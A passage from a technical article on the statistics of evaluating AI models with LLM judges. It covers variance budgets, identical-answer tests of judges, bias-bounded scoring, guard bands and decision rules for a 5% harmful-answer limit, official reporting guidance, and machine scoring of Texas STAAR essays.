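| 1 judge, 1 prompt, 1 run | 141 | 3.9 |
| 3 runs | 423 | 3.8 |
| 3 times as many items | 423 | 3.5 |
| 3 prompts | 423 | 3.1 |
| 3 judges | 423 | 2.4 |
| 3 judges and 3 prompts | 1,269 | 2.0 |
| 3 judges, 5 prompts, 8 runs | 16,920 | 1.9 |

Three runs with the same judge and prompt barely reduce the standard error on this benchmark, although repeated runs are the easiest to collect. Messing reports that using three judges and three prompts cuts the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, while the largest design costs 120 times as much as the first and gains only another 5%. An operator who can't spend more can lower the error by 9% by using fewer items and more judges.

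Messing recommends estimating the components with a small pilot on the operator's own task. He tested this on a different task, judging the political ideology of answers, by using 30 of 150 items to predict the variance of the full run. The pilot correctly identified the main source of variance for both ratings from 1 to 5 and pairwise comparisons. Its predicted variance was within 6% of the full result for comparisons but about 26% too low for ratings. The pilot items were part of the full data set, so a pilot on new items might be less accurate.

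### Why naive intervals get worse with more items

The naive standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √N. For a 94% safe rate and 141 items, it is √(0.94 × 0.06/141), or 2.0 points, about half the 3.9 points in the table. It leaves out the error that all the verdicts share because they come from the same judge and prompt.

Messing checked how much this matters by treating each of the 45 combinations of judge, prompt and temperature as a separate small benchmark. Their naive 95% intervals contained the average of the whole experiment 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that used the variance components. The 80% is probably an overestimate, because the target was an average over the same 141 items, so an unlucky selection of items could not cause a miss. For ratings of political ideology, naive coverage was only 49%.

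Adding items makes the coverage worse. From the components above, the shared error of a single judge and prompt has a standard uncertainty of about 3.3 points, and it stays there however many items they grade. If the errors are roughly normal, naive intervals behave like this:

| Items | Naive standard error, in points | Actual standard uncertainty, in points | Coverage of a naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
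| 141 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 33% |
| 12,000 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 10% |

The score gets slightly more accurate as items are added, but the interval shrinks much faster than the error. AILuminate's official test set has 12,000 prompts, so the number of items in the last row is realistic. Version 1.0 of the benchmark used several judges, but since version 1.2 it has used a deterministic evaluator that MLCommons trained.

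Messing's own simulation shows a steeper fall, from 45% coverage with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. He rescaled the effects of judge, prompt and temperature to similar sizes, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate coverage on real benchmarks. With real judge scores for Chatbot Arena, coverage was reasonable at 100 matches but fell to 78% at 2,000.

### How far to trust the budget

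The model is linear, so it treats a rise in the safe rate from 94% to 97% as equal to a rise from 50% to 53%. The first rise doubles the odds of "safe", a far larger change in odds than the second. When Messing refitted the data with a logistic model, which works with odds, the share of single-verdict variance from judges disagreeing about particular items rose from 44% to 87%. The ranking of the main sources of variance is therefore more reliable than the percentages. Messing recommends the linear model for rates between 30% and 70%, and his simulations did not test rates above 90%.

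A 94% safe rate also means only about eight of the 141 answers are unsafe, so few items carry much information. Most of the disagreement comes from borderline cases, often over whether a refusal was good enough. The 141 items are not fully independent, because four models answered the same 36 questions. If answers to the same question tend to be unsafe together, the item row in the budget understates the uncertainty. The average covers all four models, but a leaderboard needs a score for each. With about 35 items per model, the standard uncertainty of each score would be roughly 2.8 points even with the whole panel.

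Three judges are very few to represent all judges. If they were a random sample from a normal population, a 95% interval for the true spread in leniency would run from about half the observed spread to more than six times it. The largest row of the budget is therefore also one of the least certain. However, Messing found that the judge-related share of the variance stayed between 68% and 83% when any one judge was left out, so no single judge explains the result.

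Stronger judges may not agree more. Messing compared the original judges with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 of the items. Disagreement about particular items made up 61% of the variance for the newer panel and 24% for the original one. He concludes that the disagreement is genuine and doesn't come from mixing strong and weak judges. This seems plausible, but the original panel's share was 44% on the full set, so the figure seems to depend heavily on the items. A larger share also doesn't necessarily mean more disagreement in absolute terms.

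The small effect of prompt wording depends on which wordings the experiment includes. A model wrote the alternatives as close paraphrases of one instruction, and independent writers would probably produce a wider range. In a separate test on multiple-choice questions, Messing excluded a wording that produced many cut-off answers because it didn't ask for a letter. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the variance from under 3% to 70%.

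### Errors that all the verdicts share

A variance budget shows how much verdicts change when the judge, prompt or item changes, but it can't show an error that every combination shares. Disagreement between judges is still a useful warning that a verdict may be wrong. Messing compared judges' verdicts with the majority view of nine people who labelled 50 answers about state institutions for propaganda. The judges matched the majority on every item in the third where their verdicts varied least, and on 55% of items in the third where they varied most. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised accuracy only from 76% to 80%, since any bias they shared remained.

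Averaging can also hide that the judges are measuring different things. In the pairwise version of the ideology task, Claude Haiku preferred the first answer in 5% to 15% of comparisons, GPT-4o in 22% to 34%, and Gemini in 55% to 71%, depending on the prompt and temperature. The average was 34%, which is not typical of any of them. Messing left this task out of the coverage results because a wider interval would not fix this problem. Such judges need testing on items with known correct answers.

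### Testing judges on identical answers

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that compare two answers by giving them two copies of the same answer. Any verdict other than a tie is a false preference. A laboratory can check a light sensor in a similar way by covering it. Any current that still flows is called dark current, and it comes from the sensor itself.

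The original experiment used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark with a known better answer for each question. In the identical-answer test, the judge saw the better answer twice. In the second test, it saw the better answer and a worse one of similar length, in both orders. The judge's instructions were either a neutral rubric, to decide which answer was better, or a strict rubric, to pick a winner only if the advantage was material. The table includes two judges from the original experiment and one that Usami and colleagues later ran on the same questions. The last three columns count verdicts out of 204.

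| Judge and rubric | False preferences on identical answers | Better answer chosen | Tie | Worse answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 168 (82%) | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 120 (59%) | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 178 (87%) | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 162 (79%) | 14 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 2 of 102 | 182 (89%) | 12 | 10 |
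| gpt-oss-120b, strict | 0 of 102 | 177 (87%) | 15 | 12 |

(One verdict from Qwen2.5 with the strict rubric was unusable.)

A result of 0 out of 102 is still consistent with a true rate of up to 2.9%, according to the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which Badshah and colleagues also used. Usami and colleagues required this upper bound to be at most 5%, and the lower bound on how often the judge chose the better answer to be at least 75%. Both original judges met the first requirement with either rubric, but both missed the second with the strict rubric, though Qwen3.6 missed it only narrowly.

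Both tests are needed because a judge that always answers "tie" never shows a false preference but also never identifies a better answer. Conversely, with the neutral rubric, gpt-oss-120b chose the better answer more often than any other judge in the table, but its two false preferences put the upper bound on its false-preference rate at 6.0%. That bound is too high to show that the rate is low, but it is only weak evidence that the rate is high.

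In some jobs, a tie is also less harmful than a wrong choice. Qwen2.5 chose the worse answer less than half as often with the strict rubric as with the neutral one. When it picked a winner, it was right 88% of the time under the strict rubric, compared with 83% under the neutral one. An operator might prefer the strict rubric if ties go to a human reviewer, but not if every comparison needs a winner.

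The comparison with a covered sensor has a weakness, because a language model may detect that the two texts are identical. In an earlier experiment by Usami and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B correctly called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical non-blank answers. On 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist of requirements, it never called a tie, and in 58 of them it chose the same position in both orders. The two answers in a pair may not have been exactly equal in quality, but a preference that follows position when the answers swap places is clearly an error, and the identical-answer test missed it.

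Equivalent answers with different wording would make a harder test, if someone can establish that they are equivalent, which is possible for computer code. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 pairs of different programs and checked that both programs in each pair gave the same output for every allowed input. Three newer judges called every pair a tie and also nearly always recognised faulty programs, though the tasks were simple.

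Blank answers need a separate check. Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner in all 80 comparisons between two empty or whitespace-only answers. Pooling these with the 40 ordinary pairs gives a false-preference rate of 67%, which is not accurate for either kind of input. This problem can occur in safety benchmarks when a tested model returns nothing.

Good overall results can also hide a weak area. On 485 further questions, Qwen3.5-35B showed no false preferences and chose the better answer 80% of the time with the strict rubric, but only 38% of the time on questions about following precise instructions.

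The judges in Messing's safety experiment label one answer at a time, so the identical-answer test won't work on them in this form. A similar check would mix in answers whose labels are beyond dispute, such as plainly harmless or plainly dangerous replies. The harmless replies would reveal false alarms, and the dangerous ones would reveal a judge that passes everything.

### Bias-bounded evaluation

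Some biases are easy to measure but hard to remove. An operator can reformat an answer without changing its content and see how far its score moves. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose altering the scores so that a measured bias can move them only a limited distance. The procedure has four steps:

1. Judge a fixed batch of answers. Then repeatedly change one answer in a way that should not matter, such as its formatting, and judge the batch again.
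2. Compute the sensitivity Δ, which is the root-mean-square distance between the original scores and the new ones.
3. Choose a tolerance τ and a failure probability δ. The goal is that such a change moves the batch's scores by more than τ with probability at most δ.
4. Pull every score x towards a centre μ, so that it becomes αx + (1 − α)μ with α below 1, and add a little random noise.

Compression multiplies the sensitivity by α. If the failure probability is split equally between the bias and the noise, the guarantee requires

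α·Δ·√(2/δ) < τ

Suppose reformatting an answer typically moves its score by 0.2 points, and the operator wants a tolerance of 0.5 with a 1% failure probability (δ = 0.01). Then √(2/δ) is about 14, so α must be below 0.5/(0.2 × 14), or about 0.18. At that limit, two answers that were three points apart end up about half a point apart.

This guarantee comes from compression, and the noise contributes nothing to it. The theorem sets only a maximum for the noise, whereas in differential privacy, the field that inspired the method, more noise gives more protection. For 500 scores with these settings, the noise could have a standard deviation of at most 0.014 points, even if the judge had no bias.

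Compression doesn't correct a ranking, however, because it shrinks real differences as much as it shrinks the bias. Suppose a judge's bias toward bullet points raises model A's score from 3.0 to 3.4, above model B's 3.2. With α = 0.17 and a centre of 3.0, A gets 3.07 and B gets 3.03, so A still wrongly ranks above B. The smaller gap helps only if users of the scores treat small gaps as inconclusive, for example by acting only on differences of at least half a point.

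Feuer and colleagues tested the method with four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. The adjusted scores had correlations of 61% to 99% with the original rankings, and most combinations of judge and bias were above 80%. Compressing scores towards a fixed centre does not change their order, so any change in the ranking must come from the noise or another part of the processing. A high correlation does not show that the adjusted scores are accurate, because the original rankings contained the bias. The tolerance is 0.5 in the paper's main results and 0.05 in its list of settings, so it is unclear how strict the tested guarantee was.

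One of the two biases in those results does not fit the theorem well. To measure how far a judge departs from its own rubric, Feuer and colleagues predict its overall verdicts from its scores on the separate criteria. They use √(1 − R²) as the sensitivity, where R² is the share of the variance in the verdicts that the criteria scores explain. But the theorem needs a distance between two sets of scores, and √(1 − R²) is not such a distance. Some of the unexplained variance may also reflect sound judgment that the criteria failed to capture.

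The guarantee covers only the batch and the kinds of change that the operator tested, along with any unknown bias whose effect is no larger. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish whether the scores are accurate, and that testing too few changes could make Δ too small. The guarantee also covers changes to only one answer at a time, but a model may use bullet points in every answer.

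For a benchmark, it seems better to leave the scores on their original scale and include the formatting bias in the uncertainty budget. If the operator knows which way formatting shifts a model's average, it is better to correct for the shift, as JCGM advises. If the direction is unknown and the shift could be up to 0.2 points either way, the new row in the budget is 0.2/√3, or about 0.12 points. The operator should not divide this by the number of answers, because the answers all share the model's style.

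## Deciding whether a model passes a safety limit

Suppose a developer may release a model only if at most 5% of its answers to risky prompts are harmful. The estimate from a judge's verdicts, corrected for the judge's errors, is 3.4%, with a standard uncertainty of about one percentage point. Whether the model passes depends on how the decision accounts for that uncertainty. Testing laboratories face the same question when they certify products, and they have to answer it before they measure anything.

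### How laboratories declare a pass

A decision rule specifies how a laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty when it accepts or rejects an item. Under the simplest rule, called simple acceptance, an item passes if its measured value is within the limit. JCGM points out in its 2012 guide that such a pass can have up to a 50% chance of being wrong, because an item measured exactly at the limit is as likely to be over it as under it.

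A test can pass an item that breaks the limit (a false acceptance) or fail one that meets it (a false rejection). Metrologists call the probability of a false acceptance the consumer's risk, because whoever uses the item often bears the consequences. They call the probability of a false rejection the producer's risk, because the producer loses a sale.

A guard band reduces the risk of either false acceptance or false rejection, but increases the risk of the other. A laboratory that mainly fears false acceptance sets its acceptance limit inside the official limit. Traffic police set theirs above the speed limit, because they need clear evidence before they punish anyone. JCGM calculates that police using a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% should ticket drivers in a 100 km/h zone only at readings of 107 km/h or more, if they want to be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding.

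JCGM's main worked example is a factory that makes 1,500-ohm resistors, which must be within 0.2 ohm of that value. The machine's output has a standard deviation of 0.12 ohm, so about 10% of the resistors are out of tolerance. The factory measures each one with a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohm and accepts only readings within 0.18 ohm of the target, which leaves a guard band of 0.02 ohm at each end. These are the average results for 100 resistors:

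| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Within tolerance | 83 | 7 |
| Out of tolerance | 1 | 9 |

Only about 1% of the accepted resistors are faulty, but 7 of the 16 rejected ones are fine. Without a guard band, the same formulas give about two faulty resistors accepted and four good ones rejected. The guard band stops one more faulty resistor but also rejects about three more good ones. JCGM treats the choice between such outcomes as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of each mistake.

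ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) says that a laboratory and its customer must agree on the decision rule before the measurements, because the same result can pass with a narrow guard band and fail with a wide one. ILAC, the global association of the bodies that accredit laboratories, holds that the customer bears the risk of a wrong decision because the customer specifies the rule. That reasoning works less well for AI. When a developer tests its own model and picks its own rule, it bears the loss from a false rejection, but much of the harm from a false acceptance falls on users and third parties who had no say in the rule. This is a good reason for someone outside the company to set it.

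*Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), from the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, calls a pass worthless if nobody considered the uncertainty at any stage. It treats simple acceptance as valid only with a cap on the uncertainty, and it requires a test standard to explain how it takes uncertainty into account rather than merely assert that it does.

UKAS also covers tests that produce a label, which are closer to an AI judge's work. In one example, an inspector classifies the fading of a textile as "moderate". UKAS considers it meaningless to give a measurement uncertainty for that word, so the report instead states that the inspector misclassifies less than 0.5% of items in a proficiency test. For an AI judge, the equivalent would be its sensitivity and specificity on a named set of labelled answers.

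### A 5% limit on harmful answers

In the opening example (the numbers are invented), the judge flags 120 of 2,000 answers as harmful, or 6.0%. People have also labelled 200 harmful answers, of which the judge flagged 180, and 500 harmless ones, of which it flagged 15. Its sensitivity is therefore 0.90, and its false-alarm rate, which is one minus the specificity, is 0.03. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.060 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or 3.4%. The uncertainty budget is:

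| Source | Contribution, in percentage points | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, from 500 harmless answers | 0.85 | 65% |
| Flag rate, from 2,000 answers | 0.61 | 34% |
| Sensitivity, from 200 harmful answers | 0.08 | 1% |
| Combined | 1.05 | |

Only a harmful share above the limit matters here, so the relevant figure is the one-sided 95% upper bound, which is 3.4 + 1.645 × 1.05 = 5.2%. This bound exceeds the limit, so the developer cannot declare a pass, even though the best estimate of 3.4% is well under the limit.

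The false-alarm rate matters most because harmful answers are rare. Roughly half of the 120 flags are probably false alarms, so a small error in that rate changes the result a lot. Labelling 500 more harmless answers would lower the bound to about 4.9% if the measured rates stayed the same. Grading 10,000 answers instead of 2,000 would lower it by about as much, but labelling more harmful answers would barely help.

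The extra labels might also make the result worse. If the judge raised 13 false alarms on the new harmless answers instead of 15, it would look slightly better, but the bound would be 5.1% because more of its flags would count as real harm.

A developer who collects more labels after a near miss gets another chance to pass by luck, so a second attempt also needs its own allowance for risk. If the rule had provided for two attempts and split the 5% risk equally between them, the bound after 500 more labels would be 5.1%, and a pass would need about 950 more.

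ILAC lists several common guard bands as multiples of U, the expanded uncertainty, which is about twice the standard uncertainty. The next table applies them to the example, using the uncertainty for a model exactly at the limit. The standard uncertainty there is 1.08 points, so U is 2.15 points.

| Guard band | Chance that a pass is wrong, at most | Highest corrected rate that passes |
|---|---|---|
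| None (simple acceptance) | 50% | 5.0% |
| 0.83 U | 5% | 3.2% |
| U | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 1.5 U | 0.16% | 1.8% |
| 3 U | one in a million | none |

At 3.4%, the model passes only by simple acceptance, and even that is doubtful because ILAC's sample wording for simple acceptance requires U to be less than a third of the tolerance, and here U is 43% of the limit. With the widest guard band, even a model with no harmful answers would fail, so anyone who wants that much assurance needs a better measurement first.

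A bare "fail" would also be misleading because, if nothing else is known about the model, there is about a 93% chance that its true rate is below 5%. Both accreditation guides allow more than two outcomes. In ILAC's scheme, a result inside the guard band is a "conditional pass". In one of UKAS's examples, the laboratory accepts a component if it has at least a 95% chance of meeting the limit, rejects it if the chance is 90% or less, and otherwise reports "undetermined". Under that rule, the model's result would be "undetermined", which seems the fairest description of the evidence.

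### A certification test for imperfect judges

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this kind of calculation into a formal test. The test starts from the hypothesis that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit α, and certifies the model only if the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough. With Se for the sensitivity and F for the false-alarm rate, it works as follows:

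1. Estimate Se and F from m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless answers with human labels.
2. Work out the flag rate to expect from a model exactly at the limit, which is α′ = F + (Se − F)·α.
3. Subtract a margin for uncertainty to get the cut-off c.
4. Let the judge grade n answers, and certify the model if it flags a smaller share than c.

For a 5% risk of false certification, the cut-off is

c = α′ − 1.645·√[ α′(1 − α′)/n + α²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − α)²·F(1 − F)/m₀ ]

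In the example, α′ is 7.35% and the margin is 1.54 points, so the cut-off is 5.8%. The model needed at most 116 flags to pass, but it had 120, so it fails. The margin is a guard band on the scale of raw flags. Everything in the formula is known before the judge grades the new model, so an evaluator can publish the cut-off in advance.

The theorem bounds the risk of false certification by the chosen 5% plus an error term that shrinks as the samples grow, but it doesn't quantify that term for a given number of labels. This is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee claimed in the abstract. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may be imprecise when failures are rare or the calibration set is very small, and they suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for such cases.

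The theorem also describes the guarantee as conditional on the calibration set, which seems too strong. Suppose the judge's true false-alarm rate is 2%, but the 500 harmless labels happened to give an estimate of 3%. A model exactly at the limit would then pass about 15% of the time. The 5% guarantee can hold only on average over the calibration sets an evaluator might have drawn. A developer who tests ten models against one unlucky set gives all ten the same advantage.

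The experiments support the average guarantee. In simulations with a 25% limit, 100 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, the test kept false certifications under control. It also did so on two collections of toxic comments, where the models under test were small toxicity classifiers and the judge was Llama-3.1-8B. A third experiment tested a chatbot, Alpaca-7B, on safety data with judges of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The test certified good models more often when the judge was better. Combining several prompts for the judge also helped, by raising the judge's sensitivity and lowering its false-alarm rate.

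Prediction-powered inference, which uses the same labels and verdicts, usually certified good models more often than the new test did, especially with poor judges. Feng and colleagues accept this loss because their test shows how the judge's errors affect the decision. Neither approach came close to an ideal version of the test that uses the judge's exact error rates. This "oracle gap" comes from having to estimate those rates.

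### When human labels alone do better

An evaluator could also ignore the judge and test the human labels directly. Feng and colleagues prove that with large samples the judge-based test is more likely to certify an acceptable model only if

(Se − F)² > [ α²·Se(1 − Se)/θ + (1 − α)²·F(1 − F)/(1 − θ) ] / [ θ(1 − θ) ]

where θ is the model's true failure rate. The formula assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the model's own answers and that judge verdicts are plentiful. The left side is the square of Youden's J. The right side compares the noise from estimating the judge's errors with the noise in a plain count of human labels.

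The judge in the example does not meet this condition, because the left side is 0.76 and the right side is 1.01. The judge-based test therefore needs about a third more labels for the same precision. To meet the condition, the judge's false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 2.1%. With a 25% limit and a model that fails 15% of the time, the right side drops to 0.45 and the same judge is well worth using. A judge that looks useful in an experiment with a generous limit can therefore be a poor choice for a strict one.

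The requirement becomes very strict for rarer harms. If 1% of the answers are harmful and the limit is 5%, even a judge that never raises a false alarm needs a sensitivity above 96%. This matters less in practice, because a model that far below the limit needs few human labels to pass.

People could have tested the model without a judge by labelling 700 of its answers, chosen at random. If they had found 24 harmful, also 3.4%, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound would be about 4.8%, and the model would pass. The 700 labels in the example cannot be such a sample, because they include 200 harmful answers, and finding that many at a 3.4% rate would mean labelling about 5,800. They must come mostly from other models or from deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers. Reusing them may save money, but it assumes that the judge makes the same errors on the new model, and that assumption was badly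 wrong in some of Fiedler's comparisons.

Evaluators must also choose the judge on data separate from the calibration set. If they try five judges on the calibration set and keep the one that looks best, its measured error rates will be too low. Feng and colleagues recommend a separate validation set or, if none is available, a stricter test that accounts for the number of judges tried.

### What official guidance asks evaluators to report

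The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it and invited comments until the end of March. The draft groups its voluntary practices into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The announcement sets no separate requirement for judges. International guidance from July 2026 still cited the January draft, and a newer NIST draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers a different kind of evaluation. ("SI" is the US administration's current term for AI.)

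In NIST's finished report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. They tested 22 models on three benchmarks. According to the accompanying summary, NIST's *New Report*, two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy include the added uncertainty from which questions the benchmark happens to contain.

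The same distinction applies to safety limits. A developer who promises that at most 5% of answers to risky prompts will be harmful is presumably making a claim about future prompts, so the upper bound has to include the uncertainty from sampling prompts, as the 5.2% bound does. If the limit applied only to the 2,000 answers already collected, the upper bound would be 5.03%, which is still slightly above the limit.

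Keller and colleagues recommend a type of regression that estimates each question's difficulty and separates variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. In a safety test, this could distinguish a model that always fails on a few prompts from one that occasionally fails on many. However, the method treats scores as given, and NIST's summary does not cover correcting them for a judge's errors.

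The most specific advice on judges comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* document of July 2026. The network brings together nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan, and the European Union. Its document, written for outside evaluators, asks them to:

- validate the judge against human judgements on a representative sample;
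- check the judge for bias and calibration;
- use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for every model they compare;
- keep the judge's logs as well as the tested model's;
- report results with standard errors or intervals.

It also suggests that evaluators consider using several judges or rubrics, measure how well the judges agree, and use techniques such as prediction-powered inference. If a fixed rule could do the scoring, they should weigh it against a judge whose verdicts vary from run to run.

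These steps would supply most of the inputs for the 5% example, but the network's document does not cover the decision itself. It excludes the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A limit on harmful answers falls largely within these exclusions. The document also contains no instruction to report the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the number of labels used to estimate them, or a decision rule.

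An accredited laboratory has less freedom. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, a report that declares a pass must identify the results it covers, the specification, and the decision rule, unless the specification already contains one. An AI evaluator could meet the same standard in a few sentences:

The limit is 5% harmful answers. Before grading, the evaluator set the rule that the model passes if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the corrected rate of harmful answers is below 5%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90, measured on 200 harmful answers, and its false-alarm rate is 0.03, measured on 500 harmless answers. Corrected for these errors, the rate is 3.4%, with an upper bound of 5.2%. Because the upper bound is above the limit, the evaluator reports the result as undetermined.

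### Guard bands and acceptable models

Developers can object that guard bands keep acceptable models off the market, and the example supports this objection. The table shows how often a model would pass, calculated with the formulas of Feng and colleagues. The last column assumes 10,000 graded answers and 2,000 harmless labels.

| True share of harmful answers | No guard band | Guard band for 5% risk | Same risk, more data |
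|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | over 99% | 89% | over 99% |
| 3% | 97% | 59% | 99% |
| 4% | 83% | 23% | 60% |
| 5% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 6% | 18% | under 1% | under 1% |

With the original data and a guard band, a model with 3% harmful answers fails about four times in ten. This is a serious drawback, especially if the model would have replaced a more harmful one. But without a guard band, a model with 6% harmful answers passes almost one time in five, and in four independent attempts it would have a better than even chance of passing at least once.

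Good models fail mostly because the measurement is poor. With more data, the model at 3% nearly always passes, while the risk of certifying a model at the limit stays at 5%. Guard bands also give the developer a reason to collect better data, because a smaller uncertainty widens the range of results that pass. Under simple acceptance, a developer whose model is slightly over the limit benefits from a noisy test.

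The objection is stronger when the limit already includes a margin. ILAC notes that some standards set limits that already allow for typical measurement uncertainty, and that a further guard band is then unnecessary. If a regulator chose 5% because serious problems start at 8%, adding a full guard band counts the same uncertainty twice. The regulator should therefore state whether the limit allows for judge error and, if so, how much. It could also set one guard band for all evaluators, as the World Anti-Doping Agency does for its laboratories, and cap each evaluator's uncertainty.

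Failing to show that a model passes does not show that it violates the limit. A regulator who wanted to penalise the developer for exceeding 5% should have to show, to the same standard of proof, that the true rate is above 5%. In the example, that would take a flag rate above about 8.9%. Between 5.8% and 8.9%, the evidence supports neither a certificate nor a penalty, and the sensible next step is to collect more labels under a rule that allows for a second attempt.

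## A state exam graded by machine

Exam authorities also compare an uncertain measurement with a fixed limit when they decide whether a pupil's score is high enough to pass. A computer program now marks most written answers in the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which pupils take from third grade into high school. The Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, introduced this scoring engine in December 2023, after a redesign replaced many multiple-choice questions with written ones. The agency says that marking everything by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). It has compared the engine with human scorers on more than 900,000 answers, but a pupil's report gives only one score.

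### How the engine scores an essay

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers to 24 questions. Eight questions asked for an essay and the rest for a short answer worth one or two points. When people mark an essay, two scorers each give it 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions such as grammar. The agency adds their marks, so the reported scores run from 0 to 6 for ideas and from 0 to 4 for conventions. If the two scorers differ by more than a point, the agency doubles an expert's mark and uses that instead.

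The engine learns from answers that people have already scored. It uses features of the writing, such as spelling and sentence variety, and features related to meaning. For each part of the essay score, one model learns to predict the first scorer's mark and another the second scorer's. Each model gives a probability for every mark, and the engine combines them as if the two scorers worked independently. For example, the probability of a total of 2 is

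P(2) = P₁(0)·P₂(2) + P₁(1)·P₂(1) + P₁(2)·P₂(0)

To return the most probable total, the engine computes the full list of probabilities that Bilson and colleagues recommend, but it reports only that total.

Another model uses the pattern of these outputs to predict whether the engine's score will match the final human score. The agency turns that prediction into a percentile and sends answers below the 10th percentile to a person. A percentile only ranks answers against each other, so it is not a calibrated confidence. An engine that scored 95% of answers correctly and one that scored 60% correctly would both flag about a tenth of them.

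Developers first train the engine on field-test answers. In spring 2024 they retrained it on answers from the live exam and rescored everything. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring if an engine doesn't match human scoring well enough, then has the engine reprogrammed and rescores the affected answers.

### Which answers a person reads

In 2024, people set the final score for about 28% of answers. The figures for automatic zeros and the remainder in this table are calculated from the agency's percentages.

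| Treatment | Share of answers | Final score from |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 9.6% | a person |
| Low confidence, by the original or the retrained engine | 16.4% | a person |
| Unusual answer | 2.3% | a person |
| Automatic zero | about 4.5% | the engine |
| All others | about 67% | the engine |

An answer counts as unusual if, for example, many of its words were not in the training answers or the two models' marks differ by more than a point. Only the random check shows how well the engine grades in general, because the other answers that people read were chosen for being difficult or odd.

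The engine automatically gives a zero to some essays, such as those with eight words or fewer or those in which at least 80% of the text matches the reading passage or the instructions. About 10% of all essays, and nearly 16% in third grade, got a zero this way. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) told the public that answers with such codes go to human scorers, but six of the nine codes in use in 2024 triggered an automatic zero. Most of these zeros are probably deserved, but the random check excludes these answers, so the agency's agreement figures could not reveal a mistaken zero.

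### How often people agree

Two trained people often disagree on a score, so it would be unfair to expect the engine to match a human every time. The table shows how often two marks were identical, averaged over the questions of each type. For essays, it uses individual scorers' marks and the average of the engine's two models.

| Type of mark | Random check: two people | Random check: engine and person | Low confidence: two people | Low confidence: engine and person |
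|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, 0–1 | 94% | 96% | 88% | 85% |
| Short answer, 0–2 | 76% | 79% | 69% | 60% |
| Essay ideas, 0–3 | 64% | 67% | 54% | 54% |
| Essay conventions, 0–2 | 69% | 70% | 55% | 53% |

On the random check, the engine agrees with human scorers slightly more often than they agree with each other, but that doesn't make it a better marker. A model that predicts the typical mark avoids the inconsistency of individual scorers. For short answers, the comparison also favours the engine because an expert had already settled any known disagreement between scorers.

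The confidence signal works for short answers, where the engine's agreement falls more than people's does when confidence is low. On low-confidence essays, both fall by similar amounts. These essays seem hard for anyone to mark, so a human score on one is also quite uncertain.

For the reported ideas score, from 0 to 6, the engine's total matched the human total 54% of the time and differed by two or more points about 10% of the time. Removing the low-confidence essays would raise the match to only about 58%, by a rough calculation from the agency's figures. The agency has no matching figure for two separate pairs of people, but its other statistics allow an estimate. It reports quadratic weighted kappa, which is

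κ = 1 − D²/E²

Here D² is the average squared difference between two sets of scores, and E² is the average expected if the scores were paired at random, which equals the sum of the two variances plus the squared difference between the two means. On the seventh-grade essay, κ between engine and people was 0.90 and E² was about 7.5, so the typical difference was √(0.10 × 7.5), or 0.86 points. For two individual scorers, the same formula gives a D² of 0.42. If scorers err independently, two pairs' totals would typically differ by √(2 × 0.42), or 0.91 points. Across all eight essays, the typical difference is 0.8 to 1.1 points between engine and people, and an estimated 0.9 to 1.1 between two pairs of people. The estimate ignores the experts who re-mark large disagreements, but it suggests that replacing the engine with two more people would not make essay scores much more consistent.

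The engine can still be consistently too harsh or too generous on a question. On the third-grade essay, people gave full marks for conventions to 16% of the randomly checked answers, while the engine gave full marks to 9%. The engine's average score was 1.39 points, and the average from people was 1.54. This gap is within the agency's tolerance, but it affects every third-grader whose essay the engine scored. The agency also compared results by sex, ethnicity, poverty and English-learner status, and found nearly all questions within its limits for every group.

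### What rescoring requests show

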